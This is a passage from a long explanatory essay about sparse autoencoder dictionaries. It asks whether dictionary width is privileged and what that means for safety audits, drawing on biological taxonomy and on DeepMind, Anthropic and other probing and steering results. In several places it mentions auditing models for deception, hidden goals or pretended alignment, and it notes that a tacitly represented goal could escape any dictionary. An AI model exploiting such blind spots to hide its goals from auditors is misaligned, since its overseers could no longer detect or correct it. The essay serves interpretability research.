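Even so, the conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises as listed, because two dictionaries could differ in thousands of latents and still lead auditors to the same finding about deception. The argument also needs the premise that these differences affect properties auditors care about. That premise is plausible but not established. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a domain of low-frequency concepts, and whether a dictionary has a latent for a rare concept depends heavily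 on width. But the paper also says that researchers had not yet explored which conditions produce the most fine-grained safety latents.

### The stopping problem

An auditor might respond by training wider dictionaries until no new features appear, but would not know when to stop, even with unlimited money. *Domain specific SAEs*, a post about training dictionaries on chosen subjects, describes the hope that greater width will eventually capture all of a model's features, including those that matter for safety, and calls this approach extremely expensive.

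Widening a dictionary can keep adding latents even after every feature has one. Smith cites Leo Gao of OpenAI, who observed that a wide enough dictionary could have one latent for every data point. A reader of Till's post made the same point: such a dictionary would have perfect reconstruction and sparsity but would discard all the structure in the data. So a new latent in a wider dictionary doesn't prove that the narrower one was missing a feature, and an auditor who keeps widening the dictionary until new latents stop appearing may end up with a copy of the training data.

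An auditor would do better to count only new latents that add information, as stitching tries to do. Suppose the auditor doubles the width, going from 10 million live latents to 20 million, and finds no such latents. Templeton and colleagues' rule for how rare a concept can be and still get a latent implies that the larger dictionary should mostly add concepts that occur between once in 10 million tokens and once in 20 million. If nothing new appears, there are probably few concepts in that range, but this is no evidence about a property that occurs once in a billion tokens.

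Setting a target for reconstruction error doesn't solve the problem either, because very rare properties hardly affect the average error. Training a dictionary on text from one domain makes that domain's concepts more common, and so easier to find at a modest width. But the auditor has to choose the domain first, so this approach can't be relied on to catch dangers that nobody thought of.

Smith also questions one reason for thinking that many features remain to be found. Anthropic's researchers speculated that Claude 3 Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than their dictionary of 34 million latents contained. Smith thinks a major reason for such estimates is that models can recall facts for which nobody has found a latent. Such recall is good evidence of missing features only if a model must have a separate direction for each fact it can recall.

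### What a complete list could still miss

Smith gives a reason to doubt that assumption, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly without having such a part. A chess player probably represents the board explicitly, but can move a knight correctly without any part that stands for the rule about knights.

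AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, might prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep. The preference then comes from the search as a whole, and an observer may not be able to read the reasons for it from any one place in the program. Smith uses this example to show that a system can plan without representing its reasons explicitly, though he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. If a language model pursued a goal in a similar way, no dictionary, however wide, would have a latent for that goal.

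An auditor may also be unable to interpret a latent that does exist. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable has a definite function, but may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. An auditor who looked only at the text that activates such a latent would struggle to work out its function.

Both points count against enumerative safety, but neither depends on grain. They would still apply if everyone agreed on the right width.

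### How much the argument rules out

A weak version of the argument rules out only claims that a model lacks a given feature or that a catalogue covers all its features. Smith's position is close to this. He distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees, and says that looking for explicit representations may be perfectly useful to someone who wants examples of worrying behaviour. He objects to strong claims about a model's safety that rest on a catalogue of its features.

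The weak version doesn't need all the premises to rule out a guarantee today. If existing dictionaries are incomplete, they can't guarantee that a feature is absent, even if a privileged grain exists. The premises about privileged widths and translation are needed for the further claim that a larger budget won't solve the problem, because there is no agreed complete list of features to aim for.

On a strong version of this view, an auditor can't base any claim on a dictionary, including the claim that a dangerous feature is present. This also requires the premise that a latent is evidence about the model only if its grain is privileged. None of the three works behind the argument states that premise, and it is hard to defend. For example, Bricken and colleagues' evidence for their Arabic latent would still hold even if a wider dictionary split that latent into ten.

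Grain can still affect how an auditor describes what is present. Smith studied how Pythia, a family of small open models, handled relative clauses, and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But for many of these latents, the texts that produced the strongest activations suggested a more specific role. An auditor who relied on those texts alone would have described the latents too narrowly for the computation Smith was studying. In the same way, the claim that a latent represents an intention to deceive users could be wrong even if the claim that increasing it makes the model lie more often is right. The second claim depends on an experiment and would still hold if the latent were relabeled.

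Comparisons between two models can involve claims of both presence and absence. One good latent may support the claim that the new model has acquired a particular feature. The claim that nothing else has changed has the same problems as any other claim of absence.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and it includes auditing and safety among the uses. This is compatible with the weak version, because a method can find unforeseen dangers without finding all of them.

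### Where opponents part company

Some defenders of sparse dictionaries can reject the premise that auditors treat a feature as absent from the model when the dictionary has no latent for it. If an auditor uses a dictionary to generate leads and then confirms each one by other means, a missing latent deprives the auditor of a lead but doesn't invalidate the others. This defence gives up enumerative safety but keeps most other uses of dictionaries in auditing.

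Anyone defending claims of coverage must dispute the premise about translation. If wider dictionaries only split the concepts in narrower ones and added missing concepts, an auditor could trace any finding from one width to the next. Choosing a grain would then be much like choosing between families and genera in biology. The main difficulty for this defence is composition, since a latent for "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square".

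A third response is to accept that current dictionaries have no privileged width but expect a better training method to find one, as Till hoped. Anyone who takes this view has to answer Smith's question about dogs and greyhounds, or show that the answer follows from the model's own computations.

One could also accept everything the argument claims about dictionaries but deny that it matters in practice, because auditors using dictionaries of very different widths might still reach the same verdict on the same model. Testing this requires repeating the same audit at several widths.

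## The view that grain is a harmless choice, as in biological taxonomy

A zoologist surveying the beetles in a wood might report 30 families or 400 species. Both counts are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. Families may be enough to compare the wood with a forest on another continent, but someone deciding whether to fell it needs to know about species. Similarly, one could say that a dictionary with one latent for base64 and a dictionary with three describe the same model at different grains. On this view, no grain is privileged, and auditors don't need one that is, because they can use whichever suits the job.

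### Levels of description

Nobody appears to have worked out the comparison with taxonomic ranks in detail for sparse dictionaries. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask come close in their post on meta-SAEs. They argue that latents have parts, then point out that natural scientists also describe systems at several levels, such as cells and organisms or atoms and molecules, and that each level is useful in some contexts.

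Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, though they discuss how to break a network into parts in general, not how wide to make a dictionary. They object to the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition, whatever a researcher wants to explain. Biologists don't assume this about a body. A neuron's firing can be one step in an explanation of how part of the brain works, and a smaller mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, explains how the neuron fires. Neither mechanism is more real than the other, and which one matters depends on the researcher's goals. Williams and colleagues give detecting deception as one goal that could determine which decomposition to use for a neural network.

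There is a little evidence that no single decomposition is correct. When Huben and colleagues varied the weight on the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly. If one level of sparsity matched the model's real structure, we might expect the curve to bend there. They took the lack of a bend as some evidence against a single correct decomposition, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments. In the discussion under *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith says that he would expect a similar sudden change if there were "ground truth" features to find, and that he knows of no evidence for such a change, even in toy models. These curves are weak evidence, because composition could smooth out the bend even in a model with true features.

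*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* raises a more basic doubt about the word "feature": researchers tend to define features as the basic operations of the algorithm a network implements, but there may be no unique, clean algorithm that it truly implements.

However, levels differ from ranks. A cell is part of an organism, whereas a lion is a kind of cat. The comparison with levels fits composition better, since molecules have parts and chemists still find it useful to talk about molecules. A latent for "blue square" could be a useful unit in the same way. But a chemist can list the atoms in a molecule, while the meta-SAE left almost half the variance in the latents' directions unexplained. Atoms are also smaller than molecules, whereas "scientist", a part of the Einstein latent, is a broader concept than Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask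 acknowledge that meta-latents may not be a lower level, and that a specific person may be the better abstraction in some contexts.

### Three conditions for a harmless choice

Ranks make for a more demanding comparison, because a zoologist can convert between them. Anyone with the species list for the wood can work out the family list without going back to look at the beetles. Three facts about taxonomy make the choice of rank harmless, and each corresponds to a condition that dictionaries would have to meet:

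1. Lower ranks nest inside higher ones. Every species belongs to one genus, and every genus to one family. In the same way, each latent in a wide dictionary would have to fall under exactly one latent in a narrow dictionary, and be active only where that broader latent is active.
2. Every organism has a place at each rank. Anything that a latent represents at one width would therefore need a latent at every other width, even if only a broader or narrower one.
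3. Taxonomists using the same method largely agree. Two training runs with the same method, width and data would have to produce nearly the same latents.

If dictionaries met the first two conditions, an auditor could carry findings from one width to another. Finding a lion means finding a member of the cat family, so positive findings carry over from narrow categories to broad ones. Negative findings carry over from broad categories to narrow ones, because establishing that an area has no members of the cat family also rules out lions.

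The inference from negative findings would be very useful in a safety audit. If every narrow latent for a form of deception fell under one broad latent, and that broad latent stayed inactive on a set of texts, an auditor could rule out every narrow form in those texts, including forms nobody had thought of. If the third condition also held, a second auditor could check the result by training a new dictionary.

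All three conditions are in some doubt. Stitching revealed wide latents that resemble several narrow ones, and *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the sparsity penalty can replace a general latent, such as one for punctuation, with specialised ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports general latents that fail to fire where they should, which would make the inference from a silent broad latent unsafe. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries trained from different random starting points on a small Pythia model. One of its measures of agreement, on which 1 is a perfect match, ranges from 0.51 to 0.82 across five methods at one level of sparsity.

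A few exceptions needn't ruin the comparison, since biological classification has exceptions of its own.

### Biologists' disagreements about species

Biologists widely regard the ranks above species as conventional. They can discover that one group of beetles branched off from another, but no further discovery would show that the branch should be called a family instead of a genus. Even the claim that species are natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature however people classify things, is now somewhat controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* entry, species were once the standard example of a natural kind, but chemical elements have since taken over that role.

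Biologists have over twenty prominent definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* entry. One groups organisms that can interbreed and produce fertile offspring, another groups organisms with a unique shared ancestry, and a third groups organisms that share an ecological niche.

These definitions differ in more than grain. The interbreeding definition doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, so it leaves most organisms outside any species. Definitions based on ancestry recognise considerably more species than the interbreeding definition. Some biologists see this as a drawback, because limited conservation money would have to cover too many species. If a population is a species on only one of the definitions, the choice between them might affect whether anyone protects it.

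Microbes are harder still to classify. One definition of a species groups microbes whose genomes can recombine, and another groups lineages held together by natural selection in a particular ecological role. The two sometimes sort the same microbes into different species. Microbes pass genes to their neighbours as well as to their offspring, so different parts of a microbe's genome can have different ancestries, and microbiologists who compare different genes get different classifications. This is the closest that biology comes to composition. A microbe with genes from two lineages doesn't fit neatly under either one alone, just as a "blue square" latent belongs under both "blue" and "square".

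Philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct definition of a species. Monists think there is, even if biologists have yet to find it. Pluralists think several are correct. John Dupré, a pluralist, accepts the definitions based on interbreeding, ancestry and ecology, as well as groupings that matter to cooks. Marc Ereshefsky is stricter and requires a species to be a continuous line of descent, but he thinks different biological processes divide the tree of life into different types of lineage. Both are pluralists because they think the living world itself has several overlapping structures, not because human knowledge is limited.

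Pluralists say that a definition must meet ordinary scientific standards, such as making testable assumptions. This is their reply to the obvious worry that pluralism allows any classification at all. For neural networks, Williams and colleagues similarly propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Dupré calls his position promiscuous realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* article treats it as one of the three most prominent accounts of natural kinds. In *Promiscuous Realism*, Wilson (1996) agrees that debates about species are a sensible place to look for support, but criticises Dupré's argument from them against essentialism, the view that members of a kind share an essence.

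The third account, which treats kinds as clusters of properties, may suit latents best. In the philosopher Richard Boyd's version, members of a kind share enough properties to allow better-than-chance predictions, and some mechanism keeps those properties together. Most dogs have four legs, for example, but a dog with three is still a dog. Latents at several grains could pass this test. A latent would pass if its activity helped to predict the model's behaviour and something in the model explained why, but not if it merely happened to reduce the training loss.

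### Whether the untidiness helps

Biologists make discoveries without a privileged rank or an agreed definition of a species, which counts against the strong view that an auditor can't base any claim on a dictionary that lacks a privileged grain. Ereshefsky doubts that "species" names a real category but accepts that *Homo sapiens* exists. One could similarly doubt that "feature" names a single kind of thing and still accept the evidence for the Arabic latent.

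The disagreements among biologists are weaker evidence that the choice of width is harmless. Darwin thought that naturalists drew the line between species and varieties for convenience. Yet he held that the arrangement of living things into groups within groups was "evidently not arbitrary like the grouping of the stars in constellations". Common descent had produced it. Two zoologists who disagree about whether to call a branch a genus or a family can still agree about which animals belong to it.

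Biology therefore has no privileged rank, but animals do have something close to a privileged tree, which the ranks cut at different heights. The comparison with taxonomy works for dictionaries only if the model contains something that plays the same role as the tree. Otherwise, dictionaries of different widths could be more like the constellations of two cultures, which are made of real stars but can't be translated into each other without going back to the stars.

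The biologist Kevin de Queiroz offers a monist proposal that would avoid the problem. He argues that all the competing definitions agree on the essential point, that species are separately evolving lineages, and that interbreeding and ecology are only evidence of where one lineage ends and another begins. Someone could likewise say that a model has one set of features and that each dictionary gives imperfect evidence about it. De Queiroz's critics reply that biologists still need the disputed definitions to decide what counts as a single lineage. An auditor who took this approach would similarly need a way to recognise a feature without relying on the dictionaries.

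### Choosing a width by task

Leask and colleagues offer a more modest version of the view, which doesn't need the three conditions. They advise trying several dictionary widths and keeping the one that suits the task, though they acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right width for a given task.

In *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that mark out regions in medical images, the researchers chose a dictionary width by comparing expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of entries in the activation vector. The smallest dictionary gave broad latents that were harder to interpret. The largest split concepts further, but a much higher share of its latents never became active. The researchers kept the middle one for its balance of reconstruction, active latents and interpretability.

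Those criteria evaluate the dictionary itself, and a dictionary that does well on them could still lack the latent that a particular task needs. A researcher who wants to remove certain knowledge from a model can test each dictionary by how completely the knowledge disappears and how little else changes. If a dictionary of a different width works best for the next task, switching to it is as harmless as a zoologist switching from families to species.

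A reader of *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argued that it is better to split features too much than too little, because researchers can still trace a model's computations when some features are split more than necessary. The same reader noted that splitting everything as far as possible would take exponentially many latents. For example, a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of 20 independent yes-or-no features would need $2^{20}$ latents, or about a million, to represent what 20 latents could.

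Smith illustrates what gets lost with a Jorge Luis Borges story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale". His names are as precise as numerals, but they don't show that one number is twice another. A dictionary made up of combinations would have the same defect. An auditor might find the latent for a particular dishonest answer without seeing what it has in common with other dishonest answers.

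### Searching for something unknown

Defenders of the pragmatic approach could reply in several ways to the objection that an auditor looking for an unforeseen danger has no score for choosing a grain.

The auditor could practise on known targets, for instance by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, finding the dictionary width that reveals it most reliably, and using that width on other models. This would help to find unknown dangers that resemble the planted behaviour, especially in how often they occur. Rarer concepts need wider dictionaries, so finding a concept that appears once in a million tokens would be little evidence that the same width could reveal one that appears once in a billion.

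The auditor could also search dictionaries of every width instead of choosing one. If each dictionary is twice as wide as the one before, seven dictionaries running from 16,384 latents to about a million contain some 2.1 million latents in total, only about twice as many as the widest alone. The search might find a broad latent for a pattern that is scattered across narrow ones, or a narrow latent for something that a broad one blurs. This largely meets the objection for an auditor who wants leads, but it doesn't support a claim that something is absent, because anything too rare for the widest dictionary will probably be missing from all seven.

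If dictionaries met the conditions on nesting and coverage, an auditor could search them much faster. Suppose that 1,000 broad latents each covered 1,000 narrow ones. The auditor could read all the broad ones, find five that looked suspicious, and then read only the narrow ones under those five, for a total of 6,000 latents instead of a million. But this shortcut would miss any dangerous latent that had no suspicious broad latent above it, so an auditor who used it without checking the conditions might be worse off than one who read narrow latents at random.

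The pragmatic view is therefore much stronger for exploration than for guarantees. In a later review of his own essay, Smith says that people still find sparse autoencoders valuable for exploration and debugging. He is glad that people now treat them more as approximations than as a search for the model's true variables, but he leaves open whether they are worth the resources spent developing them.

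## Why some teams deprioritised sparse autoencoders in 2025, and the replies

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries, deprioritised sparse autoencoders in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, an informal report on experiments the team didn't think would make a good paper. Lewis Smith had already doubted in his 2024 essay that models consist of simple features a researcher could list. His colleagues shared some of that doubt, but they based their decision mainly on practical tests in which simpler methods did better than dictionaries.

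### Detecting harmful intent

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't check a dictionary against them. Smith and colleagues looked for an indirect test. They reasoned that if dictionaries will one day help with ambitious tasks, such as catching a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make possible something that is hard to do without them. The test had to be a task that people care about for its own sake, with a good alternative method for comparison.

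The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, Gemma 2 9B. A classifier learns to do this from requests labelled harmful or harmless. The training data included four jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that users add to a request to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. The researchers kept two other jailbreaks for the final test. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. They had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the final test. Because the final test used new jailbreaks and different collections of requests, it was out-of-distribution, meaning that its examples differed in kind from the training examples.

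A linear probe for this task takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation vector, while a sparse probe takes a weighted sum of only a few latents. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar requests, but thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe has thousands of numbers to weigh, so it can easily rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A sparse probe that used latents for violence and danger, for example, would be less able to do so.

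The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. Single-latent probes did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new requests of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

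One possible reason was that the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, without any of the chatbot's own replies, so the researchers trained them further on chats. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent nearly matched the probe. Retraining the dictionaries from scratch on chats made no clear further difference.

They also gave linear probes the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original vector $x$. With the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, this lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018 on new requests of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution ones. Training the dictionaries on chats reduced the out-of-distribution drop to 0.039. Some of the information that the dictionaries discard therefore matters mostly on unusual inputs, and an auditor who tested only ordinary inputs would underestimate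 the loss.

Dictionaries did help the team find a flaw in its data. Early on, the team noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests was for question marks. The harmful requests were all instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The researchers removed such accidental differences before they trained the final probes, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to the dictionaries. Without that clean-up, the linear probe would presumably have relied on the same differences and done worse on unfamiliar requests.

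The comparison was also lopsided because the linear probe scored 0.999, so the dictionaries couldn't have beaten it by a noticeable margin. The team couldn't have known this beforehand, and was surprised by how well the probe did.

### What part grain played in the decision

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the poor result, and guess that several of them apply at once:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not give a good sparse probe.
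- It may be a simple combination, but of concepts that the dictionary's latents capture badly.
- The dictionary may have no latents for some of the concepts.
- Accidental patterns in the training data may have latents that are just as good as those for the concepts that matter.

Grain could be involved in any of the first three explanations. Composition and absorption distort latents, and a concept may be missing because the dictionary is too narrow. The first explanation is closest to the philosophical dispute, because "harmful intent" may be a category that people find useful but the model doesn't use. The team points out that this would be a problem for safety work, which needs such categories. But it could also mean only that harmful intent is vague and depends on the values of whoever labels the examples, though it would then be odd for a linear probe to generalise so well.

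The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that models lack a privileged grain, and the team didn't claim that it does. The team thought it was clear that current dictionaries are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and was unsure whether such concepts exist. It added that a decent approximation might still be good enough to debug a strange behaviour or detect deception, even if nobody ever finds the true features. The lack of a privileged grain was therefore not a sufficient reason to stop.

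Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later listed his reasons for changing his mind. Several attempts to use dictionaries for practical tasks had failed. The few successes either seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. Researchers also kept finding defects: composition, absorption, missing features, and latents that fail to respond to many examples of what they supposedly represent. The first three are related to width, as the stitching and meta-SAE experiments showed. So grain influenced the decision as a source of practical faults, not as an argument that the whole project was misconceived.

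A side experiment in the same report shows how a dictionary's grain can also mislead the people who evaluate it. Researchers often measure a dictionary's interpretability by averaging a score over all its latents. Suppose a dictionary has a million latents for activation vectors of 4,000 numbers. If 996,000 of them each represent one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while the other 4,000 do all the reconstruction and are uninterpretable, then 99.6% of the latents are easy to interpret, but an auditor looking at typical text would mostly see the uninterpretable ones. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. They also tried penalising latents that are active very often, which removed most of them with only a small loss in reconstruction. But they warn that the penalty may just have split each frequent, uninterpretable latent into several rarer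 ones that are no easier to interpret.

### What the team did and did not give up

The team described its decision as a change of priorities for the near future. It expected dictionaries to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models, and it didn't want everyone to stop working on them. But it no longer thought that a little more work on them would make models easy to understand, and it speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single result, because nobody knows which tasks suit dictionaries best or which of their faults can be fixed.

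The team planned to compare related models and to study models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It recommended that anyone still working on dictionaries study their faults rather than try to improve the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. It named Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested widths at once, as an encouraging example. It also suggested that people who no longer hope for canonical units might accept somewhat worse dictionaries if they take much less compute to train.

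In December 2025, Nanda led a further statement arguing that the original plan of reverse-engineering whole models had not advanced its near-term goals enough, and that researchers should choose their work by its practical value. The team continued to work on dictionaries, however, and in the same month released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection for the Gemma 3 models.

Another group may have had reasons closer to the question of grain. Lee Sharkey helped introduce sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023, along with Huben and Cunningham. Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that Sharkey's group gave up on them because of its theoretical views about what concepts in a transformer are. The group now tries to find the parts of the computation itself by decomposing the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how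 the model processes any input, instead of the activations that an input produces. Garriga-Alonso doesn't explain the group's theoretical views, so his account is weak evidence that they concerned grain. Decomposing weights also requires deciding how finely to split them.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

The DeepMind team cited several results from other studies as further reasons. The broadest came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which is not fully independent of the DeepMind work because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. It covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the most important ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

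They asked what a practitioner would gain from adding sparse probes to five standard methods, which range from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, then measures it on separate test data. The researchers ran this procedure with and without sparse probes among the options. It guards against a common way of making a new method look better than it is, which is to try many versions and report the one that happened to do best on the test data.

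With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure selected a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made positive examples as rare as 5%.
- They corrupted up to half of the training labels.
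- They changed the test data, for example by translating it or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Sparse probes did not improve the average result in any of these conditions. In the last two, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression instead of letting a practitioner choose. On the eight tasks with changed test data, logistic regression usually did better.

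Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for sparse probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this was because the probes had used latents from every token of a text, while the competing method had no good way to combine information across tokens. When they used only the last token, sparse probes won on 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when they let sparse probes use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when they also gave the competing probes a way to pick out the most relevant tokens.

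They also tried all the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the layer and found that width made relatively little difference. L0, the number of latents active on each input, mattered more, and probes improved as it increased. This is some of the most direct evidence on grain so far, and it appears to favour the view that the choice of grain is harmless. If a wide dictionary splits "basketball player" into several latents, a probe that can use 16 or 128 latents can add them back together.

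But the probe needs labelled examples to work out which latents to add together. An auditor without such examples has to recognise unaided which latents belong together. The finding is also an average over properties for which somebody had already collected data, and most of these are nothing like a goal that a model acts on once in a million conversations. It suggests that width matters little for detecting familiar properties with labels.

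One of the failures shows how grain can still matter. On a task that involved recognising the phrase "living room", a single latent with the machine-written description "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active in English and not active at all in French. It captured a narrower concept than its description, and someone who trusted the description would have concluded that the French text did not mention living rooms.

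As in the DeepMind study, latents were good for exposing faulty data. A latent for ungrammatical text often failed to match the labels in a well-known collection of sentences, and when the researchers checked, many of the labels looked wrong. The combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Another latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's mainly by responding to full stops, because more of the ChatGPT texts ended with one. But the researchers found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems. They still thought dictionaries might have an advantage, because a researcher can examine each latent in a sparse probe separately, while a linear probe has only one direction to inspect.

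Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a verdict on the method. They also concede that even a dictionary of a model's true features might improve probes only slightly.

### Steering, and a partial rebuttal

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model to include the concept in its answers. For each model layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero overall.

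| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| The latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The latent that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

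The last two rows show how much the detection result depends on descriptions. Each concept was the published description of some latent, but a different latent was often much better at detecting it. Much of the dictionaries' deficit in detection therefore came from bad descriptions rather than a lack of suitable latents. Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. But choosing a better latent did not improve steering. The linear probe steered even worse than the latents did, although it was among the best methods for detection, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept can still be bad for producing it.

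Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, though prompting still did better. Steering worked almost as well without the step that selects latents by their effect on the model's output, so latents that reliably detected a topic could generally also steer the model towards it.

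This is good evidence that AxBench underrated the best latents. It is weaker evidence that a dictionary will contain a good latent for any concept someone needs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching pairs of latents and tags. They also required at least 50 examples of each tag, which they suspect favours popular topics that the dictionary was more likely to have learned. Someone who has to steer a model away from a particular danger can't choose the concept to suit the dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as a controlled way of damaging the model, more useful for confirming what a latent stands for than for practical control.

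### Does sparse probing test a dictionary?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test what the team thought it did. Nanda had said that people originally hoped dictionaries would find concepts nobody had thought of, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. He accepted that the first hope was still promising, and said the team had tested the other two. Marks replied that even a dictionary with perfectly clear latents and nothing missing might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought the arguments for that idea had been rather weak to begin with, and that it might be false for every possible dictionary.

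A reader of the DeepMind report made a related point by imagining a model that has no concept of harmful intent but does have one of "schmarmful" intent, which agrees with human labels of harmful intent 98% of the time. A perfect dictionary would contain a latent for schmarmful intent, but the linear probe would still match the human labels better because it is trained on them. Yet an auditor who wants to predict the model's behaviour should care about the concept the model uses. As a fairer test, the reader suggested using the latents to predict what the model will do next, for instance whether it will refuse a request.

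If this is right, a dictionary could have the privileged grain and still perform worse than a linear probe. The probing results would then not be evidence about whether such a grain exists. They would still matter to a company that wants to block harmful requests, because it needs to detect what people mean by harm.

Nanda replied to Marks along those lines. He said that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result, and that it was only one of his reasons. But he argued that if the case for dictionaries is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if the sparse probes had come a close second. He inferred from the size of the gap that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or because the dictionaries were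 poor.

His two possibilities do not settle the question about grain, but his practical point still holds despite the reader's objection. A team that wants to monitor a chatbot today has good reason to use a linear probe, whatever the model's own concepts are.

Marks also questioned which method had really lost. He gave three examples of simple techniques catching up with dictionaries:

- In an exercise where teams searched for a model's hidden objective, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning did well.
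- Linear probes exposed the same faults in datasets as latents did.
- In a test of removing gender bias from a classifier, deleting gendered words worked well.

He thought the right conclusion depends on the case. The success of the ordinary search should mainly lower people's estimate of interpretability in general, because it showed that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than people had realised. The result on faulty datasets counts mostly against dictionaries in particular, because using a probe in that way is arguably interpretability too. But a linear probe used only to classify inputs, without looking at its direction, doesn't explain anything about the model, so when it does better than a dictionary, the task may never have needed an explanation.

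### Vague interpretability

Marks realised from the discussion that many people had valued dictionaries as a step towards enumerative safety, which needs an exhaustive and accurate account of the model. He agreed that they had good reason to be disappointed, but his own expectations had always been lower. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, then vague, approximate interpretability should already be useful, and he was happy to treat dictionaries as an elaborate way of clustering activations.

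On this view, the lack of a privileged grain is hardly a problem, because a clustering method can be useful without finding the one correct set of clusters. Another commenter, who also regarded dictionaries as a kind of clustering, said that such methods work inconsistently. They leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places, and a person then has to correct the results. Once somebody has a definite hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will usually test it better.

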